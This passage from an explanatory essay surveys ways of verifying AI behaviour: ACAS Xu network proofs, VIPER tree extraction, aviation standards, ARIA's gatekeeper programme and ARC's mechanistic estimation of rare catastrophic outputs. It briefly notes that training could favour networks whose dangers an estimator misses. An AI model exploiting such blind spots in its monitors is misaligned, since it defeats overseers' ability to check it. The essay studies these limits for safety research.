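| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted |
| 9. Other aircraft nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved |
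| 10. Other aircraft far away, different network from property 6: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

The runs that finished took about ten days of computing in total, for networks far smaller than a language model. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed. They kept the rounding error small but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness, so the results marked "proved" in the table are not quite certain.

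The refutation of property 8 exposed an input on which the network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. Thirty-five networks failed property 2. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn when the other aircraft is far away. The researchers investigated this behaviour and decided it was acceptable, so the networks did not need to meet property 2.

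The ranges matter as much as the results. Property 3 covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the other aircraft almost directly ahead and flying in almost the opposite direction. The two aircraft fly at speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second, so they are closing at about 1,940 or more and would meet in less than a second. The proof that the network never reports "clear of conflict" at that point is useful, but a turn of 3 degrees per second would hardly help by then. Katz and colleagues proved what the network advises, and suggested combining this with other work to show that an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision, which would require a model of how aircraft move.

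### VIPER

A year later, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, tried an easier target. They left the neural network out of the final system and put a decision tree in its place. Their method, VIPER, starts with a trained network that plays a game well and uses it as a teacher:

1. The teacher plays, and the program records each state of the game and the teacher's move.
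2. The program draws a sample from these records, in which states where a mistake would be costly appear more often.
3. It trains a decision tree on the sample.
4. The tree plays, the program adds the states it reached together with the moves the teacher would have made, and the process returns to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the program keeps the best tree.

The weight of a state s in step 2 is V(s) − min Q(s, a). V(s) is the total reward the teacher would collect from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the total if the player first makes move a and the teacher then takes over. The minimum is over all moves, so the weight is the reward lost by making the worst one. In Pong, where a player moves a paddle to return a ball, the weight is close to zero while the ball is far away, because the teacher can still recover from any move. It is large when the ball is about to pass the paddle.

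This weighting seems to keep the trees small. On Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while an older method without the weighting needed 7,967. (*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later found that VIPER's trees still don't offer the best trade-off between size and performance.)

Bastani and colleagues did their most complete proof on a toy version of Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes, which played perfectly in tests. They gave a general-purpose solver the tree, the rules by which the ball moves, and the claim that the paddle never misses. The solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it.

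A tree with 31 nodes fits on a page, but a reader could easily overlook this fault, because it arises from a sequence of moves rather than from any single node. Testing had also missed it. The researchers had averaged the teacher's score over 50 games, and by the rule of three even 50 perfect games are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

They found two repairs. One was to add a node at the top of the tree that makes a safer move in the problem region, and the other was to lengthen the paddle by one unit. The solver then proved in under five seconds that neither version ever loses. The proof covers an endless game without simulating one. If the ball always moves vertically by at least 1 unit per step on a screen 20 units high, it needs at most 40 steps to go down and come back up. The solver therefore only had to show that a ball falling from the upper half of the screen always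 turns upwards within 40 steps, since the same argument then applies to its next descent.

The counterexample did not affect the original network. Copying the network into a tree had apparently introduced a fault, although the network may have had other faults that nobody could find. Rudin warns about such differences between a model and its simplified copy, but they don't undermine this proof, because the tree is the system that plays.

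In a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, a tree with three nodes kept the pole up in every test. The solver proved that the pole would stay up, but only for the first ten time steps and with simplified physics. Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove stability, meaning that the cart and pole return to their target position after a small disturbance. Despite its perfect score, the tree was not stable, and neither was its teacher, the network it was trained to imitate, because the score had rewarded only keeping the pole up. The researchers had to train a new tree with a different teacher before they could prove stability for small disturbances, again with approximate physics.

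*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) couldn't prove that its 769-node tree for playing Atari Pong never loses, because it had no mathematical description of how the game moves. It could prove only that small changes to a given state don't change the tree's move, which took under 3 seconds per state. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds to do the same for a network on four states and gave no answer on a fifth within an hour. This is the paper's clearest evidence that structure makes proof faster. The speed doesn't depend on the tree being readable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that VIPER, the method that produced the tree, grows deep trees that people can't work through, even though a machine can always list the rules behind a move.

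### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation is a natural place to use such proofs, but its existing standards don't fit neural networks well. They call for engineers to trace requirements to lines of code, and no line of code corresponds to a trained weight.

Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), published as a concept paper, sets objectives for AI that assists or cooperates with people. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, found that formal methods can supply evidence for some of these objectives by helping to show that a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended. The project tested these methods, alongside statistical techniques, on a network that estimates how much longer mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last. The estimates go to maintenance staff on the ground, who have far more time to catch an error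 than a pilot on a collision course.

A developer can offer a proof as part of the evidence for a small network, but there is still no settled rule about how much the proof counts. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had yet to publish its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

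The joint industry standard is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, set up a committee in 2019 to cover equipment that uses machine learning. EUROCAE calls the resulting document ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. A draft went out for public comment in August 2025, with publication planned for June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents are due in mid-2027, including one on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produced VIPER's teachers.

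### Proofs about the wrong thing

A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the specification captures what people want or that the world model matches the world. Critics regard this as the main weakness of the approach, and the two early cases show why.

Property 2 of ACAS Xu was too strict, which wasted some effort. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nobody looks for the problem. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, but that specification still holds when a thief logs in with a stolen password. It is difficult even to draft a specification that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that this would require a very detailed world model, since whether advice does harm depends on facts about the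 person who receives it.

Errors in the world model can also go unnoticed. The proof for toy Pong assumes no friction and perfect bounces. If the paddle sometimes stuck for one step, the proof would remain valid, but the player could still lose. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), doubts that anyone could prove in advance that an AGI would stay close to its original goal. He adds that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

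Defenders, including Omohundro, have answers to much of this. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current physical theories are accurate within known limits, and that a specification can require the system to stay inside those limits. That seems right, but physics is probably the easy part. They acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure.

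Proponents of this view suggest handling human behaviour by listing everything that people might do and proving that the system is safe in every case, which avoids having to predict what anyone will do. But a broad list may leave no action that is safe in every case. If a self-driving car has to allow for any pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment, it may be impossible to prove that it can drive down a street safely.

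They also argue that a guarantee can account for doubts about the model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved that the system is safe for n steps if the model is right. The system is then safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.0001, the guarantee is about 90% for 1,000 steps but less than 0.01% for 100,000 steps. The second figure is only a lower bound, so the system may still be safe, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful. In practice people would probably estimate ε by comparing the model with observations, which brings back the limits of testing.

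Another reply is that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough for an accurate model to exist. This is less convincing than it sounds, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every plan the system might try.

Their most general answer is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and writing them down in a world model at least lets others check them. Similarly, an engineer who states the maximum load of a bridge's I-beams is easier to correct than one who just says the bridge is strong. This answer supports using proof to organise assumptions, but it doesn't support the claim that a superintelligent system "can't do what's provably impossible", because the impossibility holds only in the world model.

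Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with the areas that are easiest to specify, such as computer security and access to weapons or laboratories. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann cites encouraging evidence from a US military research programme called HACMS, in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But those components were ordinary programs, and their designers could specify fairly precisely what they should do.

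### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed these ideas with £59 million. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple designed and first directed, began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and supply chains under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions against a specification and a world model.

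In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities the team would have worked on now seemed likely to arrive anyway, and ARIA would probably not have found a winner. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into open-source tools that help AI systems write mathematical models, specifications and proofs.

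In 2026, ARIA changed the programme further, dropping a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications (those in which software controls physical processes) and making cybersecurity the first priority. It explained that it had designed the programme on the assumption that the riskiest AI might not become openly available, and that this had proved wrong. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme's new aim was to make society more resilient, starting with software that attackers can't easily break. Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser.

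These reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the politics of deployment. ARIA did not say it had tried and failed to build a gatekeeper for a powerful AI, so the change of course is little evidence about whether one could work. The programme now focuses mainly on verifying software that AI writes, where specifications are easier to state, and less on bounding the AI itself.

ARIA accepted applications until 1 July 2026 from teams that would either build and verify security-critical components or try to break them. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Part of its funding goes to tools that help people find hidden assumptions and missing cases in specifications. Ammann expects this work to become the main job for humans as AI takes over the search for proofs, because the proof checker will never catch a mistake in the specification.

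## The view that structure supports estimates better than proofs

Even when a specification is perfect, proving that a system meets it may be infeasible. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects this to be usual for neural networks, because the absence of structure is very hard to prove. ARC would rather assume that a network's parts don't combine in any special way, and correct the resulting estimate when someone finds that they do.

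Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives the example of estimating what share of the whole numbers up to 2^30 (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Nothing obvious favours even or odd, so a natural guess is half. If the numbers behave like independent coin flips, the even and odd counts should differ by roughly the square root of 2^30, which is 2^15, or about 33,000. This estimate is easy to make, but proving that the difference grows no faster than roughly the square root of the range amounts to proving the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous and difficult problems in mathematics.

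### The presumption of independence

ARC's default, which it calls the **presumption of independence**, is to treat quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. The estimate that the hospital's tree outputs 5 days for 4% of patients relied on this presumption.

One calculation about neural networks doesn't need the presumption. Suppose the weighted sum Z that enters a ReLU unit follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The unit outputs max(0, Z), so its mean output is the integral of z times the normal density over positive z:

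∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dz = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

Someone who ran the unit 10,000 times and averaged the outputs would typically be off by about 0.006σ. The formula is exact.

Suppose a unit adds two such sums, Z₁ and Z₂, each with standard deviation 1, and outputs max(0, Z₁ + Z₂). If they are independent, their total has standard deviation √2 and the mean output is about 0.56. Without an assumption about their relationship, a proof can show only that the mean lies between 0 and 0.80. It is 0 if Z₂ always equals −Z₁, and 0.80 if the two are always equal. If we then learn that both sums draw on the same inputs and have a correlation of 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.69.

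The gap between estimate and proof is much wider for rare events. ARC imagines a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. If each condition holds independently for one input in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Finding a single case by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, or more than 30 years at a billion runs per second. Estimating the three rates separately takes about 3 million runs.

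But if one strange kind of input triggers all three conditions, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A proof based only on the three rates would have to allow for this. ARC's approach therefore depends on finding such connections where they exist. It relies on what ARC calls the No-Coincidence Principle, the idea that when a sensible estimate is badly wrong, there is a structural reason that someone could point out.

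### The matching sampling principle

ARC wants its estimates to be at least as accurate as those from sampling with the same amount of computation. Its **matching sampling principle** is a conjecture that this is always possible.

Let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a system with parameters θ, where x is a random input and c is some context, also random. The task is to estimate the average output over x for a given c. The conjecture is that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

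1. G(θ, π, c, ε) takes at most a constant factor longer than running M_θ on 1/ε² inputs.
2. The squared error of G, averaged over c, is at most ε² times the variance of M_θ(c, x) over x, also averaged over c.
3. G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves. With ε = 0.01, a sampler runs the system 10,000 times, and its typical error is a hundredth of the output's standard deviation. Without the context, the explanation could include the average and G could copy it, but a short explanation can't list the answer for every context.

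ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator never assumes that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has. Suppose a crude analysis of a network with n-bit inputs predicts an average output of 0, and the estimator then checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information has to estimate 100/2^n, because it has checked only 100 of the 2^n inputs. If the network outputs 1 on every input, this estimate is far too low. ARC claims that a short explanation for the constant output must then exist, and that a mechanistic estimator given this explanation will estimate 1.

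So a mechanistic estimate needn't be proven or understandable to people. It can use randomness to choose which parts of a system to examine, but it can't generalise from those parts to the rest, whether they are outputs or neurons inside the network. The rule is strict because training might produce a network that behaves well on every input anyone tries but badly on others. ARC applies a looser rule to facts about the outside world. Nobody can deduce from a chatbot's weights how often people ask it for homework help, so ARC would measure that.

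The missing definition is a weakness, and ARC's best attempt to get around it has mostly failed. The expected squared error of sampling after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over all N is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, by enough to make the sum finite. Researchers could then have searched for estimators with this purely formal property and hoped that they would turn out to be mechanistic. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture, which makes the main version very likely false. The matching sampling principle still stands, since it only requires mechanistic estimators to do as well as sampling. The formal property was also an imperfect substitute for a definition,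 because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample points evenly, often have it without being mechanistic.

### Cumulant propagation, layer by layer

ARC's most developed estimator uses cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. **Cumulant propagation** carries these numbers through a network without running it on any input:

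1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. If the inputs are independent and standard normal, every variance is 1 and every other cumulant is 0.
2. At each set of weighted sums, update the cumulants exactly. If the weights form a matrix W and the old covariances form a matrix Σ, the new covariances are WΣWᵀ.
3. At each ReLU step, approximate the new cumulants. The algorithm replaces max(0, z) with a series of polynomials and keeps the terms that matter most.
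4. Drop cumulants above some chosen order K, because there are too many to track.
5. Repeat for each layer and read off the means at the end.

A very small network shows where the errors come from. It has two independent standard normal inputs, x₁ and x₂. One unit receives x₁ and another receives 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, so the values they receive each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.6. After ReLU, the two outputs each have variance 0.34 and their covariance is 0.18. A third unit applies ReLU to the first output minus the second.

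An estimator that ignores the covariance gives the third unit's input a variance of 0.68 and predicts a mean output of 0.33. Including the covariance lowers the variance to 0.32 and the prediction to 0.23. The exact answer is 0.18. The remaining error comes from treating the third unit's input as normal, when it is exactly zero 35% of the time because the first two units are both off. Higher-order cumulants would capture some of this departure from normality. In a wide network, each unit adds up hundreds of values, so its input is usually much closer to normal.

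### Wide random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested the method on fully connected networks, also called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), with random weights. Every layer has n units, each weight comes from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, and the inputs are standard normal. The estimator receives the weights of one particular network and estimates its mean outputs.

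Running such a network once takes time proportional to n², so sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² for a mean squared error of ε². The best version of cumulant propagation needs only n/ε², so its advantage grows with width. Wu and colleagues proved this for a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a sufficiently small ε. ReLU isn't a polynomial, so the evidence for ReLU networks is experimental.

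At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the code.

Cumulant propagation was also good at estimating rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a four-layer network so that it output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the mean output a probability. They gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. A sampler with that budget does worse than guessing zero when the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower, around two in a million,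 and outperformed all the alternatives until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than the sampler's threshold.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has had similar success with some other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports that ARC's methods roughly match or outperform sampling at counting the solutions of random logic formulas, but do worse than sampling on permanents, a matrix quantity similar to the determinant.

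Depth is a more serious limit. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error for a network with L hidden layers of width n is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, so a deeper network would have to be wider to reach the same accuracy. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as depth grows without limit, or for narrow networks when the required error becomes very small.

Trained networks, which are the ones that matter, are harder still. Training can make a few high-order cumulants very important, and an algorithm that drops everything above order K will miss them. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares the random case to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the explanation after each step of training, so that the estimator always tracks the right cumulants. ARC has ideas for how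 to do this, but acknowledged in June 2026 that it had no non-trivial example that it fully understood.

### Rare outputs of small language models

An earlier comparison on trained networks favoured other methods over white-box methods, which analyse a network's internals. Jacob Hilton, who also worked on the random-network results, and Gabriel Wu (not the Wu of that paper) published it in 2025. They tried to estimate how often language models with one, two and four layers would each produce a particular rare token on inputs from a known distribution.

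Their white-box methods ran the model on ordinary inputs, fitted a probability distribution to its internal values, and extrapolated to the rare cases. Importance sampling instead searches for inputs that are likely to produce the rare token, runs the model on those, and then corrects for the search. If the search makes an input 1,000 times more likely than in normal use, a hit on that input counts as a thousandth of a hit. Both approaches beat plain sampling, but importance sampling was better. Its searches used some information about the model's internals, in the form of gradients, but it still estimated the output probability by running the model.

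This is only mild evidence against ARC's programme, because extrapolating from sampled activations is a much cruder use of structure than cumulant propagation. How to score such estimates is also open to debate. An estimate of zero for a one-in-a-billion event has almost no absolute error but is useless for safety. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) retested three of the earlier methods and a newer one on models with the same numbers of layers, using a new loss function with four settings.

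### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In mid-2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited outsiders to improve on ARC's results for random networks. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, and could have language models write their code. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* predicted that the best algorithms would not use sampling at all.

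In the first phase, which ended in August, the networks were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd scored each entry by multiplying its mean squared error by the share of the computing budget it used, counting any share below a half as a half. Sampling did best, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reported that the leading methods tended to be variations on it.

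Many of them chose their sample points cleverly. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used one fixed set of points, spread evenly over all directions, for every network. Team Puffi entered both a mechanistic estimator based on ARC's paper and a sampler (*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*). The sampler's score comes from *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a digest of contestants' write-ups that a participant compiled with a language model's help.

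| Entry | Method | Public score (× 10^−7, lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | Plain sampling | 6.47 |
| skye_nygaard | Fixed, evenly spread points | 1.55 |
| Team Puffi | Cumulants, with some fitted coefficients | about 16.5 |
| Team Puffi's sampler | Evenly spread points plus an analytic correction | 0.91 |

The team's mechanistic entry therefore scored about 18 times worse than its sampler, and worse than plain sampling. In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, another contestant's analytic estimator also lost to plain sampling, and the improved sampler that replaced it scored 23 times better.

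Analysing the weights still helped. Team Puffi's sampler used an analytic estimate of the first nine layers to correct its samples, which cut its final error by about 18%. Another result in jamesrahenry's digest suggests why the purely analytic methods lost. One contestant gave an estimator the true means and covariances at every layer, and it would have scored 0.55 in the table's units, better than any entry there. So means and covariances contain enough information for a very good estimate, but they are hard to work out from the weights because small errors build up over 32 layers.

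ARC and AIcrowd made the second-phase networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. The organisers decide the score prizes by running the entries on new networks, so the public scores from the first phase are not final rankings. ARC also set aside prizes for ideas, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods over heavy use of sampling.

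ARC chose random networks as the easier case to solve first, and it expected mechanistic methods to win there even though random networks have no learned structure to exploit. These methods may still have their biggest advantage on networks that do have it.

### Explanations that nobody can read

Someone who shares Rudin's concerns might ask what use an explanation is if people can't understand it. ARC accepts that its explanations could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible. They are meant for the estimator, and people would see only the resulting number. This gives up the benefit Rudin saw in New York, where engineers could look at a model and tell her team what was wrong with it.

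This view also gives up the simple checker in Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, which would catch any false proof. ARC doesn't require its estimator to be able to check an explanation. Suppose a training process tries many sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. An algorithm that watched the training could report this, but there may be no short way to prove it, so the estimator would have to accept the report without checking it. People would then need to trust the algorithm that wrote it.

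ARC wants that algorithm to watch the whole of training because the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. If someone scrambled a network in this way, inspecting its weights would be hopeless. (To judge how much of a network's behaviour an explanation accounts for, ARC has proposed a method called surprise accounting and tried it on the tiny AlgZoo networks.)

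A different objection is that an estimate is not a guarantee, however good the explanation behind it. Even the proven results for random networks concern average error. If the root mean squared error across networks is ε, then at most 1% of networks can have an error above 10ε, but we can't tell from the result which ones they are. A trained network isn't a random draw either, so it could easily belong to that 1%. A proof is clearly better for components where it is feasible, such as the collision-avoidance networks.

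ARC's case is stronger for systems where the only provable bound is too wide to be useful, as with the three conditions, where the proof allowed any probability up to one in a million. But ARC also hopes to train a model until its estimated probability of causing a catastrophe is acceptably low. This training would reward a network equally for being safe and for having dangers that the estimator misses, so the estimator would have to stay accurate even when training in effect selects for its errors. ARC lists this robustness among its goals, but its proven results so far cover only untrained networks.

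## The view that simple structure guarantees little

Rudin, Tegmark and Omohundro, and ARC disagree about methods, but they all expect that knowing a system's structure will reveal a good deal about its behaviour. Sceptics doubt this even for tiny systems. Some argue that no general method can predict what programs do. Others argue that for certain rules there is no faster way to find the outcome than to run them, or that a system's complexity comes mostly from its surroundings or its task.

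### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The **halting problem** is to determine whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

Suppose a program, H, could correctly determine whether any given program will halt. Someone could then write another program, D, that runs H on D's own code. D loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong about D either way, so H can't exist.

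In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result, now called **Rice's theorem**. If a property depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has that property. A hospital can easily check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines, but no general method can determine whether a program ever predicts a stay of more than 5 days. Given any program P, one can write a new program that runs P and then predicts a stay of 40 days. The new program makes that prediction exactly if P halts, so a general test for predictions above 5 days would solve the halting problem.

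The theorem rules out a verifier that is both sound and complete for all programs. It allows a sound verifier that returns "unknown" for some programs, or one that is sound and complete for a restricted class, such as decision trees.

### How small an unpredictable system can be

Even a small system can have this problem. Rule 110 updates a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. A cell becomes 0 if the values of its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour are, in that order, 000, 100 or 111, and 1 otherwise. Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that this rule can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row. It follows that no algorithm can determine, for every starting row, whether a given pattern will ever appear.

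Cook's proof requires an infinite row of cells. A ring of 20 cells has only about a million possible states, so it must start repeating itself within about a million steps, and anyone could run it for that long.

The machines in Turing's proof can also be small. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. It is in one of a few states at each step, and a table determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. In the Busy Beaver game, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, researchers start every machine of a given size on a blank tape and look for the one that runs longest before halting. To confirm the winner, they must prove that every other machine either halts no later or never halts.

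*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives a machine-checked proof that, among Turing machines with five states and two symbols that eventually halt when started on a blank tape, the longest-running takes 47,176,870 steps. The proof had to settle whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. General-purpose programs settled all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it falls into a loop, so nobody could have discovered the loop by running the machine step by step. Still, the result is also a reason to avoid pessimism, because the researcher Allen Brady had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this value.

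Nobody has settled the next sizes up. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still listed the six-state problem as unsolved on 21 November 2026. The smallest open machines have three states and three symbols, so their tables have only nine entries. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(3,3)*, there were six of them in March 2026, but two pairs behave equivalently, which leaves four separate problems.

| Size | Entries in the table | Machines still open | Date of count |
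| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 states, 3 symbols | 9 | 4, counting equivalent machines once | March 2026 |
| 2 states, 5 symbols | 10 | 37 | 3 November 2026 |
| 6 states, 2 symbols | 12 | 608, counting equivalent machines once | 30 October 2026 |

These counts are falling, partly thanks to AI. The figure of 37 comes from BusyBeaverWiki, which records that AI had helped to solve 22 other machines of that size.

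The best-known open machine is Antihydra, which has six states. Researchers have proved that its table amounts to a short piece of arithmetic, which Brubaker, in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, sets out as follows:

1. Start with x = 8.
2. If x is even, replace it with 3x/2. If x is odd, replace it with (3x − 1)/2.
3. Halt if there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Otherwise, return to step 2.

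The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Even and odd numbers seem to turn up about equally often, as if by coin flips, so the machine should never halt. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*, researchers have followed the sequence for 2^38 steps, or about 275 billion. If the rest behaves like coin flips, the chance that the machine ever halts is less than one in 10^28,000,000,000. Under ARC's presumption of independence, it is almost certain that the machine never halts, but nobody has been able to prove it.

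Antihydra also counts against the expectation that readable parts are enough to predict a system's behaviour. Its mechanism is fully known, and its rules are easy to follow. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, used AI to find similar short rules for eleven more six-state machines and to prove that the rules describe those machines exactly. No one yet knows whether the eleven machines halt.

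The standard axioms of arithmetic cannot settle whether some larger machines halt. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists one such machine with 372 states, built in February 2026. People designed it to have this property, and nobody knows whether any of the open six-state machines share it.

### One pass through a network, or many

Bounding the output of a single pass through a ReLU network is much easier. The network's inputs fall into at most 2^m linear regions, where m is the number of units, and linear programming can find the highest output in each region. The highest of these is the exact bound. This procedure always ends, so the problem is decidable, but it is NP-hard, and no known method is fast on every network. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so it could have up to 2^300, or about 10^90, regions.

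When a network's output becomes its next input, the same method works for any fixed number of passes, because ten passes through a network amount to one pass through a network ten times as deep. But the method can't check a specification that covers every future pass, since no fixed depth is enough.

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine. Each unit in their networks takes a weighted sum and clips it to the range from 0 to 1. Two ReLU units can reproduce this clipping, since clip(z) = max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1).

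The trick is to store a whole tape in the digits of one or two numbers. In base 4, let the digit 1 stand for a 0 on the tape and the digit 3 stand for a 1:

- The symbols 1, 0, 1 become s = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375.
- To read the first symbol, the network computes clip(4s − 2). Here 4s − 2 is 1.4375, which clips to 1.
- To remove that symbol, it computes 4s − 3 = 0.4375, which is the code for 0, 1.

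Siegelmann and Sontag showed that a single network of 886 units can run any program by storing a Turing machine's tape as two numbers, one for the part to the left of the machine's position and one for the rest. So no algorithm can tell, for every input to that network, whether its computation will ever finish.

**Saturated linear maps** repeatedly multiply a list of numbers by a fixed matrix and clip the results to a fixed range. In a related result, Vincent Blondel and colleagues proved in 2001 that no algorithm can determine, for every such map, whether all starting points eventually approach zero. The clipping does, however, guarantee that the numbers stay within the range.

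These proofs need numbers with unlimited digits, which real computers don't have. A network that carries 16 numbers of 32 bits each has 2^512 possible states. If it receives no new inputs, it must eventually return to an earlier state, and its whole future is then known. So the question is decidable for a real computer, but reaching a repeated state could take about 10^154 steps, which is too many to run in practice.

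### Rules with no shortcut

Even when a question about a system is decidable, running the system may be the fastest way to answer it. Stephen Wolfram calls this **computational irreducibility** and made it a central idea of his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*.

Two rules for updating a row of cells show the difference. Both start from a row with a single 1. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. After n steps, where n is a power of two, the row contains just two 1s, one n cells to the left of the starting cell and one n cells to the right. So anyone can write down the row after 1,048,576 (2^20) steps without computing the earlier rows.

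Under Rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour if the cell itself and its right neighbour are both 0. Otherwise, it takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. The rule is simple, but the column below the starting cell looks random. Wolfram suspects that finding the nth value in that column takes about as much work as running the rule for n steps, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether it does.

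As the prize suggests, it is hard to prove that a particular rule has no shortcut. Some systems that look irreducible turn out to have one. Brubaker describes how the mathematician Pascal Michel reduced the winning five-state Busy Beaver machine to a formula that depends on the remainder when its input is divided by 3. Applying the formula 15 times covers the machine's 47,176,870 steps.

Irreducibility doesn't prevent simple bounds either. Under Rule 30, values can spread by at most one cell per step, so if the pattern starts from a single 1, every cell more than 1,000 places away from it is still 0 after 1,000 steps.

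### A forecast that fails and a bound that holds

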